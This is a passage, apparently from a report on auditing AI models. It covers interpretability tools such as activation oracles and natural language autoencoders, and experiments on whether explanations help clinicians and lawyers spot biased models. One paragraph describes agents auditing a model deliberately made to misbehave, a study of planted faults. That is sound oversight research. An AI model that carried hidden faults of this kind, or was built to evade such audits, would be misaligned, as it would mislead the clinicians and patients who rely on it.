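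| Purity | Does the label separate real texts that strongly activate the feature from those that barely do? | Worse, if the texts mention heparin |

Machine-written labels can match human ones on these automatic scores. Arora and colleagues compared the two for eight groups of units involved in naming state capitals. Machine and human labels had nearly equal average correlations (0.774 and 0.779) for which parts of the input influenced a group, and the machine labels did better (0.812 against 0.648) for how the group affected the output. The comparison favours the machine, because the system writes several labels and keeps the one with the best score. For the group that promotes the answer "Austin", though, the machine label scored 0.437 on the inputs and the human label 0.665.

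A high average score may not even show that the features are meaningful. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a control in which researchers label features from a model with random weights. In several settings, these features scored about as well overall as features from a trained model. An auditor should therefore ask for the same scores from a scrambled copy of the model, as with heat maps.

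Patel and colleagues also automated feature grouping. GPT-5 mini labels each feature, sorts the 50 most influential ones into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and then merges or removes groups. Each graph costs about 5 to 60 cents, so 60 graphs of the kind they tested would cost at most about $36.

To compare these groups with human ones, the researchers had a language model read a description of each group and pick out the texts that activated it. The model was right about equally often for machine-made and human groups of similar size (81.7% and 81.8%, where guessing would score 50%). In a second test, the model had to pick a group's member out of ten feature labels. The machine-made groups did better (80.8% against 66.6%), but the system had used such labels to sort the features. Both tests measure whether a group's members belong together, not whether the group helps explain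 the answer.

On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the system found a group for the intermediate step (here, Texas) in 97 of 100 prompts. The researchers knew in advance what that step should be, but a clinical audit is partly meant to discover the model's intermediate steps. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to reveal the known structure of the calculation. In a medical case, a similarly coarse label might read "heart disease" when the physician needs to know whether the model distinguished heart failure from a blocked artery.

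### Asking about activations in plain language

Even with good labels, the expert still has to interpret a diagram. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, "don't speak for themselves". Newer tools produce sentences instead of diagrams.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training combines conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after the point where the activations came from. In the main example from *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers had trained a model to make a user guess the word "tree" without writing it. They copied the model's activations into the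 oracle and asked about them, and the oracle identified both the game and the word.

The secret word made this a good demonstration because the oracle could not copy it from the model's own text. Answers to most audit questions are harder to interpret. Suppose a physician gives the oracle the activations from the pre-eclampsia case, asks for the model's suspected diagnosis, and gets the answer "pre-eclampsia". The audited model may have represented that diagnosis. But the activations also carry information about the prompt, so the oracle may have reconstructed the symptoms and made the diagnosis itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* identifies this kind of reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

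The engineer can test whether the oracle's answer depends on the activations by giving it only the text of the case. If the answer is the same, the first answer is weak evidence about the audited model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) applied this reasoning to existing tests of such tools. On some tasks, descriptions of the activations appeared to add nothing to what the describing model could learn from the input text alone.

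An oracle also depends on someone asking the right question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by training two models together. The first model, *V*, turns an activation *a* into a written description, and the second, *R*, has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training aims for *R*(*V*(*a*)) ≈ *a*. This resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph in place of the list of features.

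The distance between the original and rebuilt activations measures the error of the whole description, not of each statement in it. If a description contains nine accurate statements and one that is made up, the rebuilt activation could still be close to the original. To test a suspect statement, an engineer could delete it and run the second model again. If the match is just as good without it, the reconstruction gives no reason to believe that statement.

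Experts also cannot reliably reject a description because it sounds absurd. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test, gives the example of a description about dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably not true of the computation, but nobody can rule it out, so the paper calls it "implausible" rather than "false". A physician reading a sensible description faces the same uncertainty but is less likely to notice it.

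### Agents that run the investigation

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also automates the choice of experiments, dividing the work among four language-model agents. The first proposes a hypothesis, using an index of 13,000 studies of how AI models work. The second turns it into an experiment, using a library of 32 methods. The third checks that the reported results come from completed experiments and that the conclusion still holds when the method, data or model changes. The fourth decides what to revise. A person sets the objective, so a lawyer could in principle supply the question without knowing which tool to use.

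In one case study, the system investigated why models confuse facts with someone's beliefs, a mistake that would matter to a lawyer reading witness statements. When it switched off one component of Pythia-1B, a small language model, accuracy on questions about another person's belief fell from 0.86 to 0.34, while a measure of the model's general ability to predict text barely changed. Damage to the whole model is therefore a less likely explanation for the drop in accuracy, since it would probably have worsened both.

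To measure reliability, the researchers had the system reproduce experiments from 16 published papers, and both human experts and Claude Opus 5 judged the results. It did better than both the general programming agent Claude Code and an earlier automated scientist. Reproducing a paper shows that an agent can carry out a known experiment, but an audit also has to find faults that nobody has described. All four agents in the case studies also ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the checking agent might share the errors of the agent it checks. A separate review by GPT-5.4 reduces that risk.

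Tests with planted faults are closer to an audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate a model that its developers had deliberately made to misbehave. Agents that could read the autoencoder's descriptions outperformed those using other methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. But a planted fault may be easier to find than an accidental one such as the asthma rule.

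Agents can also select which graphs people read. Patel and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 automatically labelled graphs for interest, then reviewed ten by hand and found two worth presenting. One came from a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", which the model completed with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and when the model continued the text, it named a river. An audit team could search for suspicious cases in the same way. It should also read a random sample of the rejected graphs to estimate how many faults the filter missed.

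### Checking a second model's account

Translation saves the expert from reading thousands of features, but the expert then has to judge a second model's account of the first model. A sentence such as "the model suspected pre-eclampsia because of the blood pressure" can be fluent and wrong whichever model wrote it. Using a third model as the judge doesn't solve the problem, because language models agreed poorly with a lawyer about legal highlights. Language models also produced the scores that Patel et al. and Arora et al. report. The medical experts who tested feature labels judged one label at a time, so their success does not show whether a physician could spot an error in an oracle's answer or an agent's report.

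The expert can still turn the account into a prediction about new cases. Suppose an oracle reports that a model advised against a spinal tap because it had detected that the patient was taking warfarin. The physician predicts that the advice will change if the note lists paracetamol instead of warfarin, but not if it gives warfarin's brand name. The engineer then runs both versions. The result doesn't depend on the oracle, so it can refute the oracle's account. But a correct prediction doesn't prove that the oracle read the activations accurately.

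The engineer can measure how often the translation fails by planting faults. She could train ten copies of the model to raise a patient's risk score whenever the note mentions a particular ward, and ten comparable copies without the fault, then conceal which are which. Suppose the tool reports the fault in eight of the altered copies and three of the sound ones. If the team had thought beforehand that the hospital's model had a 10% chance of such a fault, a positive report would raise that to only about 23%. Testing only the altered copies would have missed the false alarms and made the tool appear 80% accurate.

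Interventions provide more direct evidence about the model, but they need care. A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so replacing the original with an edited reconstruction changes two things at once. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a formula that avoids this:

*h*′ = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* and *z*′ are the feature activities before and after the edit, and *D* is the table that converts features back into activations. The edit adds only the intended change to *h*, so whatever the dictionary failed to capture stays in place.

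Even a clean edit to a model's activations can change its answer by a route the model never uses. Suppose a pneumothorax model has two activations. The first is 1 when a drain is present and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second is 0 for every real film, but the model adds three times its value to the score. To test a "drain" direction that mixes the two equally, an engineer copies the value along that direction from a film with a drain into one without. The activations change from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the score rises by 1.5, all of it due to the second activation.

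The radiologist would wrongly conclude that the model relies on the drain. The survey attributes this kind of counterexample to earlier work by Makelov and colleagues. The engineer could detect the problem by checking whether the second activation ever reaches 0.5 on real films, and the radiologist could do so by asking someone to erase the drain from the film itself.

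## Whether experts catch faulty models when shown explanations

Researchers can test whether explanations help clinicians resist a model's errors by deliberately biasing the model and showing clinicians its predictions. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a large experiment of this kind in *JAMA* in 2023.

### Biased models and 457 hospital clinicians

The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat inpatients. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present. The first two cases came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague, according to The Hospitalist,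 a trade publication. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations beside the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The explanations were heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

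Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models had lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 points, and the heat maps recovered only about 2 of them. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients did not have. The result surprised the researchers because they had made the maps obvious, with all of the highlighting for a biased model falling on areas unrelated to the illness.

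Clinicians have to make several inferences to use even an obvious map. They have to know that the colours show what influenced the prediction, recognise that the colours lie on bone, connect fragile bone with old age, and then give the prediction less weight. Clinicians who missed any of these steps would have had no reason to change their diagnosis.

The experiment measured the accuracy of diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many clinicians noticed the bias. Some may have noticed it and still let the prediction influence them. Each clinician saw only six predictions, from both accurate and biased models, so they had little chance to spot a pattern. The researchers acknowledge that answering a web survey differs from working on a ward, and that other clinicians might understand the explanations better than those who make treatment decisions.

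### Experiments in which the advice was always right

More favourable results often come from studies that cannot test whether anyone catches an error. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians eight cases with a suggested diagnosis, and analysed six of them. Arrows on half of the X-rays pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The arrows raised the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.66 percentage points (p = 0.042). The 3.41-point gain for radiologists was not statistically significant, perhaps because they were already so accurate.

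Every suggested diagnosis was correct, so the researchers counted physicians as accurate whenever they agreed with the advice. If the arrows had led physicians to accept any advice, right or wrong, the physicians would have scored perfectly. A senior radiologist drew the arrows, although the physicians were told that the advice came from either an AI system or an experienced human colleague. The experiment therefore shows how much a correct, expertly drawn annotation can help a non-specialist. In an earlier experiment with the same cases and some incorrect advice, physicians often failed to reject the errors, and Gaube and colleagues expect that the physicians in their own experiment would have failed too.

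*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation, since it also included only cases with correct advice. It recommends that later studies examine how different types of AI error affect people who receive explanations.

When clinicians already have a model's prediction, a heat map may add little to their accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not significant. The study was one of only eight (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

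### Individual differences among ten clinicians

An average can also hide opposite reactions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Each clinician assessed 65 images alone, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The model compared parts of each image with parts of its training images, so the explanation showed clinicians which training images the new one resembled.

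The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations. The second drop could be due to chance. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its answers. Some did worse with explanations than with estimates alone. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when explanations were added, and another's fell from 97% to 69%.

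The researchers also measured appropriate reliance, meaning how often each clinician relied on the model when it was more accurate than they were and ignored it when it was less accurate. This rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was also not a significant change. Neither age, experience nor prior opinions of AI predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved, but a hospital could not have used those answers to choose its reviewers in advance.

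Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the task was unusual because sonographers normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye. But the variation matters for audits, because one reviewer's reaction to an explanation may be a poor predictor of a colleague's.

### Written explanations and wrong advice

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation, including text. It first tested 623 people with no medical training, who each judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. An AI model was right about ten lesions and wrong about two. The table shows how much its advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

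| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They still produced the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Compared with showing only the diagnosis, they raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for other models, written reasons would raise average accuracy whenever a model was right more than about 58% of the time. Anyone choosing by average accuracy alone would have picked the type of explanation that protected people least from the AI's errors.

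The reasons were also unsuitable as evidence about the image classifier, because a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote them to justify the classifier's diagnoses. In one case the classifier mistook an abnormal mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V argued for melanoma based on the lesion's shape, colour and border. GPT-4V rarely described features that were absent, but it often treated ambiguous features as signs of the diagnosis.

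The second experiment involved 153 primary care physicians, who had to name skin diseases without a list of options. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. However, the physicians' first answers were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. Physicians who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate.

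The researchers tried to isolate the effect of expertise by giving the same task to 320 medical students. More of the students counted as "deferential", meaning that they gave right answers only when the AI was right. On such a hard task, this label doesn't prove deference. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get two cases wrong in a row 78% of the time, and would then usually count as deferential. One clear benefit of written reasons was that the physicians' confidence corresponded more closely to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.494, against 0.084 without AI).

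Radiologists provide a better test because their accuracy had further to fall. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 radiologists on 20 cases of varying difficulty from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked alone. The others received one of three GPT-4 outputs: a diagnosis without an explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those given only a diagnosis.

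Spitzer and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to radiologists' improved ability to recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list:

| Format | Share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses (following the first) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |

The ranges separate diagnoses with correct explanations from those with incorrect ones. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. These rates are based on only four or five wrong cases per format, or seven for the list, and the wrong cases were not all the same across formats. When the diagnosis was right, errors in the step-by-step reasoning did little to deter radiologists, who followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the reasoning contained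 errors and 90.8% of the time when it was correct.

Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. When it listed several possible diagnoses, the first was right in 65% of cases. In cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where GPT-4's help mattered most, and another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might make fewer errors but justify them more convincingly.

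### Highlighted text and legal work

Legal experiments have mostly tested whether highlights help people work, with mixed results. *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* describes a model that predicts legal decisions and uses its attention weights to highlight the relevant text. In a test with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably make their decisions faster or more accurate.

Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021) studied two reviewers who checked machine-written summaries of legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports that highlights based on attention weights cut the time per complaint from 148 to 83 seconds. The reviewers also said the highlights increased their trust in the summaries, but that trust could be misplaced because attention weights are weak evidence.

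Nielsen and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 206 law students, who had to find passages in a complaint and judge its quality. Machine highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while one-sentence summaries made no difference. The researchers worked with the company that uses the model commercially, and two of them were its employees. In an earlier experiment, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023) found that highlights did not change how people divided their time between the sections of a complaint, but may have changed the order or pattern of reading.

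These results are useful to a firm that wants to review complaints faster, but they don't show whether a lawyer could tell from the highlights that a model relies on something irrelevant, such as the word "represented" in the human-rights cases. In a comparable test, researchers would plant that shortcut in one model but not another, then ask lawyers which model they would trust with a client's case.

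### How explanations mislead experts

A physician who already suspects pneumonia in the right lung will find a coloured patch there reassuring, because agreement feels like independent confirmation even when the map reveals nothing about the model. Agreement can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists were 0.32 points more confident on a seven-point scale when they believed the advice came from an AI, but they were not significantly more accurate.

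Readers can mistake detail for competence. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent explanation gives readers an illusion of understanding, and that a phrase such as "irregular border" can make an ambiguous border look irregular. When the AI was right, the lay participants benefited more from written reasons than from heat maps, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for cases where persuasive explanations, even of incorrect advice, create unwarranted trust.

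Time pressure probably makes both problems worse, although these experiments offer little direct evidence of this. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit. In the ultrasound study, clinicians took 19.6 seconds per image with an explanation and 17.2 seconds without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Two extra seconds are hardly enough to compare a fetus with several earlier images and decide whether the resemblance is relevant, and a clinician on a busy ward may take even less time.

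Explanations can also fail because they contain no clue to the fault. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work that found explanations ineffective at revealing spurious correlations. Shortcuts that reviewers do not already suspect are the hardest to catch. A radiologist who is worried about chest drains can check whether a heat map highlights the drain, but one who has never thought about drains may think the same patch highlights the lung. Heat maps did not help even in the test by Kim and colleagues, where people had to consider only a picture and its caption.

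A common proposal is to have clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In the skin-disease experiment, showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points among those who received written reasons. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if they arrived before the physician had formed a hypothesis and barely helped afterwards. Hospitals may therefore face a trade-off in everyday use between limiting deference and benefiting from the AI's advice. Auditors need to find the model's faults, not benefit from its advice, so they should record their own judgement first.

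An audit team can also test whether its reviewers pay attention to the content of an explanation, using a method from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. The researchers took explanations that listed how much each item in a patient's record had contributed to a recommended insulin dose, and shuffled the contributions among the items. Experts removed any combinations that happened to be clinically plausible, and clinicians received the rest without knowing they were faulty. Rejecting such explanations is only a minimum standard for reviewers, because a real shortcut may look much more plausible.

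### One prediction and many

In all the medical experiments above, people judged one patient at a time. An auditor can compare many patients, which makes a weak clue much more informative.

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its model relies on chest drains. If it does, the heat map highlights the drain on 60% of films that contain one. A sound model's map highlights the drain on 20% of these films, because drains often lie near the edge of the lung. A radiologist who sees one highlighted drain should raise the probability of a fault from 10% to 25%, which is hardly enough to reject the model.

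Suppose the radiologist reviews 20 such films and decides beforehand to report a fault if eight or more show a highlighted drain. The faulty model would reach that number about 98% of the time, and the sound one about 3% of the time. A positive result would raise the probability of a fault from 10% to about 77%. That would give the radiologist, as auditor, enough evidence to act on, which the physician on the ward does not have from looking at the same kind of map.

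The calculation assumes that the films are independent, that the radiologist notices every highlighted drain, and that someone thought to count drains. It also assumes that the two models' maps differ. If both models' maps highlighted the drain on 20% of films, the radiologist couldn't use those highlights to tell the models apart, whether reviewing 20 films or 2,000. Planting a fault in a model can show whether the maps differ at all before an expert spends days reading them.

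Heat maps may therefore still be useful in an audit despite Jabbour's result, because her clinicians had no opportunity to compare dozens of elderly patients and notice that bone kept appearing on the maps. They might not have noticed even with that opportunity. An auditor who accepts a plausible explanation for one film can do the same for twenty in a row, so the team needs to count how often specific features appear as well as collect overall impressions.

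### Validation, readable models or explanations

Researchers draw different conclusions from these failures. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam would rely on rigorous validation of a model's outputs. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 for models designed to be readable. Others defend explanations of opaque models, as long as experts use the explanations to audit a model and not to approve individual predictions.

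The experiments are the strongest evidence for validation. Heat maps did not stop the biased models from misleading clinicians, but a simple count of outcomes could have exposed at least one of those models. If it predicted pneumonia for every one of 100 patients aged 80 or over, and only 40 had it, the 60 false alarms would reveal the fault without anyone looking inside the network. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that researchers should focus on careful validation to identify biased behaviour before a model goes into use.

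Validation can also miss faults. Someone has to think to break the results down by age, just as someone has to think to look for drains. If the outcomes reflect the fault, as they did for the asthmatics with pneumonia, the model will appear accurate in every group. Once people use a validated model, it can also have effects that nobody could predict from its accuracy alone. Nielsen and colleagues describe research by Stevenson and Doleac on Virginia, where judges received risk scores meant to divert nonviolent offenders from prison. The judges departed from the scores by being more lenient with young defendants and less lenient with Black defendants, and the overall rate of imprisonment did not fall.

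The pneumonia project is good evidence for readable models, because the later model revealed patterns that the original team had missed and was no less accurate. A readable model's curves are the actual calculation, while an explanation of an opaque model simplifies the calculation and may be wrong about a particular case.

In law, *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for systems that represent legal reasoning explicitly. It describes one that identifies factors in the text of a trade-secret dispute and predicts the outcome by comparing them with the factors in earlier cases. A lawyer can dispute a factor or distinguish a precedent, but can do neither when given only a probability. However, *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, an opinion piece in Internet Policy Review, argues that many legal prediction models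 described as "explainable" do not provide the transparency claimed for them.

Readable models are hardest to build for the tasks where experts most want help. Building the legal systems requires expensive expertise, and the step that finds factors in a text can be opaque, like the network that detects named findings in a concept bottleneck model. A readable design also doesn't guarantee that people will use the model well. The fetal-age model had comparisons with earlier images built in, but showing them to clinicians produced no significant improvement.

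Experts have used explanations to help find faults in models, such as the melanoma classifiers' sensitivity to image tint and the human-rights models' reliance on irrelevant words. Validation might have revealed that these models failed on some new images or cases, but not what the developers needed to fix.

This evidence consists of successful case studies, so it doesn't show how many faults the same methods missed or how often they raised false alarms. Both findings became convincing only when the researchers changed the input and measured the output, which shows the value of validation. An auditor can use explanations to decide which change to test, and can look for a readable model that performs equally well before accepting an opaque one.

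A controlled trial could compare these approaches. Researchers would plant different shortcuts in some of a set of otherwise similar models, then give the models to teams of experts with equal time to inspect them. Every team would receive inputs, outputs and confirmed outcomes, and some would also receive explanations. The researchers would count the faults each team found and the sound models it wrongly rejected. If the explanations did not improve those counts, a hospital would do better to spend its experts' time on validation.

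## Deciding whether an unexpected reason is a fault

Suppose an audit of a model that predicts heart failure from chest X-rays finds that the heat maps repeatedly highlight the collarbones. The cardiologists had not put collarbones on either of their lists, because they don't diagnose heart failure from them. The finding is unexpected, but it may not be a fault. Bones tend to lose density with age, and heart failure is more common in older people, so the model may be using bone density to estimate age.

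Whether it is a fault depends on four questions:

1. Does an intervention confirm that the signal affects the output?
2. Does the signal still predict the outcome at other hospitals or courts, and after people start using the model?
3. May the model use it for this purpose?
4. What harm follows when the signal fails?

This order saves work because the team avoids collecting films from five hospitals to study a signal the model ignores. If the reason is prohibited, the team can stop there, however well the reason predicts.

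### Whether the signal is real and lasting

To confirm the influence, the engineer can edit the films so that the collarbones look denser, and compare the effect on the score with that of an equally large edit elsewhere. If the score does not change, the model may still be using the same information from the ribs or spine, so the engineer should edit all the visible bones together before the team drops the finding.

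The team then needs to check the signal separately at each site. Suppose that at the first hospital, 20% of patients with thin collarbones develop heart failure, against 5% of the others. At a second hospital, where nearly all the patients are old, the figures are 18% and 17%. Raising the score for thin collarbones would be useful at the first hospital but add mostly noise at the second. The model's overall accuracy might hide this, because the model also uses heart size.

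Medical records reflect what doctors do as well as how ill patients are. Mansi and Riedl describe earlier research in which physicians ordered extra tests to protect themselves against malpractice claims. A model that treats a test order as a sign of illness would partly be measuring fear of lawsuits, which may differ between hospitals. One physician they interviewed worried that a poor recommendation could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" if it shapes the records that later support it. To guard against this, the team can test the signal on patients whose doctors never saw the model's output.

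In law, a signal that was once valid can become outdated. Valvoda and Cotterell note that when a later judgment overrules a case, the law in it becomes obsolete, but the case may still be in a model's training data. According to Santosh and colleagues, the stage of the proceedings also matters. A defendant who won because the plaintiff lacked evidence has not set a precedent for a similar case decided on its merits. Legal auditors should therefore break their results down by date, court and type of decision. The condition of the documents can matter too. Paul and Goyal removed stray dashes and page numbers from Indian judgments, most of which came from digitising handwritten papers. A model trained on the uncleaned text could have used such marks to recognise older cases.

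Very good performance does not guarantee that a model's knowledge will carry over to new situations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a chess model rated 2750, the level of elite grandmasters. Its play fell closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The pieces move as usual, so much of the model's skill must have depended on patterns from the standard game.

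### Grounds that predict and grounds that justify

In diagnosis, a stable signal that nobody can explain may be acceptable. How a model predicts heart failure does not affect whether the patient develops it, so doctors can check the prediction against what happens. Doctors have often prescribed drugs before anyone understood how they worked.

A court's decision has no comparable check, because the grounds are part of what makes it correct. Valvoda and Cotterell argue that in law, the reasoning towards an outcome matters more than the outcome. Even if a model predicted human-rights violations more accurately when it knew which country the applicant was suing, a judge could not rely on the country, because two people with the same facts would then receive different decisions. Santosh and colleagues add that legal decisions depend partly on which side argues more convincingly. A model could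 therefore learn to predict outcomes from signs of an expensive lawyer, which are not legal grounds either.

The contrast weakens when the medical signal is a protected characteristic, such as age or sex. Age is a sound basis for predicting heart failure. But suppose doctors have tested women with chest pain less often than men. The records will contain too few diagnoses of heart disease in women, and a model trained on them will score women too low. This pattern could hold at every hospital where doctors test women less often, and the model would look accurate because the recorded diagnoses contain the same error. Auditors therefore have to determine whether the characteristic affects the disease or only how doctors treated the patients.

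The answer also depends on what the score is used to decide. The hospital might reasonably use an age-related signal to offer people an extra scan, but not to deny older patients an operation that would help them. Discrimination law differs between countries, so a physician should consult a lawyer before settling this question.

Deleting the characteristic from the inputs may not stop the model from using it. For example, Indian judgments often refer to people as "Shri" (Mr) or "Smt." (Mrs), so a model could infer a person's sex even if the engineer had removed that field from the data.

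A lawyer who uses a forecast to advise a client on whether to settle wants to know what the court will probably do, and may take account of the country or the court's past record. Relying on either would be a fault in a system that drafts judgments. But Valvoda and Cotterell point out that clients must be able to depend on a lawyer's advice and can sue if it is negligent, so the lawyer needs evidence that the forecast works on undecided cases. The word "represented" would fail that test, because it predicted outcomes only through how the Court's staff laid out their documents. A forecast can also affect people's rights indirectly, for instance if law firms stop taking cases from applicants with low scores.

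Both fields therefore contain both kinds of task. An unexplained reason may be tolerable when people can check the output against a later event, but it is not when someone owes the affected person a justification.

### What happens when the signal fails

The model's reliance on bone density would most harm younger patients with heart failure, because their dense bones lower their scores. The engineer can estimate this harm by running the model twice on last year's films, once unaltered and once with the collarbones edited to an average density. Suppose that 100 patients under 50 went on to develop heart failure, and that the model flags 60 of them for an early scan from the original films and 72 from the edited ones. Relying on bone density then means that 12 fewer of these patients are flagged. It may also help the model find older patients with heart failure, so the team needs the same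 count for them.

How serious the harm is depends on what the hospital does after a low score. Twelve low scores may do little damage if every patient with symptoms gets a scan anyway, but the same error could be fatal if the hospital sends those patients home. The team shouldn't assume that a doctor will notice the error and overrule the score, because clinicians in experiments often failed to.

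### When experts disagree about the right reasons

An audit compares the model's reasons with those an expert would accept, but competent experts accept different reasons. Santosh and colleagues, for example, describe legal argument as a competition between theories, in which each side combines the facts and the law to support the result it wants. An early AI system modelled both the majority's and the minority's reasoning in *Eisner v. Macomber*, a 1920 US Supreme Court tax case. An auditor who used only the majority's opinion as the reference would mark the dissenting judges' reasons as faults.

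References drawn from court records also depend on someone's choice of which precedents to count. Valvoda and Cotterell found 2,501 pairs of a new case and a relevant precedent when they counted only the cases that judges had cited, and 856,918 when they counted every earlier case with the same claims. They acknowledge that a judge's citations are incomplete and show one person's reasoning, while the broader definition includes many cases that have little to do with the facts. The models matched the precedents poorly under both definitions, with agreement much closer to zero for the cited cases.

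Doctors also differ in their judgments. The two dermatologists who compared altered images of moles typically agreed on whether an attribute mattered but not on how often it appeared. The resident and the student who compared orthopaedic answers valued different things.

An auditor should measure how well the experts agree with each other before judging how well the model agrees with them. Suppose two lawyers each mark ten paragraphs of a judgment as decisive, and six are the same. Together they have marked 14 different paragraphs, so their overlap is 6/14, or 43%. If the model's ten highest-scoring paragraphs include five from each lawyer's list, its overlap with each lawyer is 5/15, or 33%. Although 33% is far below perfect agreement, it is not much below the 43% overlap between the lawyers.

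An average can hide that a model agrees much more with one expert than with another. If the model shared eight paragraphs with the first lawyer and four with the second, its overlaps would be 67% and 25%. The average of 46% is higher than the lawyers' overlap with each other, even though the second lawyer would reject most of the model's reasons.

The team can still draw some conclusions when experts disagree about the reference. The two lawyers may disagree about which paragraphs are decisive but agree that paragraph numbers are irrelevant, so relying on the numbers is a fault. They may also agree, for different reasons, that two cases should have the same outcome, and the team can then check whether the model gives both cases the same outcome. For everything else, the team can use each expert's list to reach a separate verdict. If the verdicts differ, the person accountable for the model's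 use should decide which view to adopt.

### Reasons that no expert had

Experts can also agree with each other and still lack a concept that the model uses. The clearest test comes from chess, where Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still detected many human ideas in its network with probes, such as threats and piece values. But when they searched the network without a list of human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns they found in its later layers.

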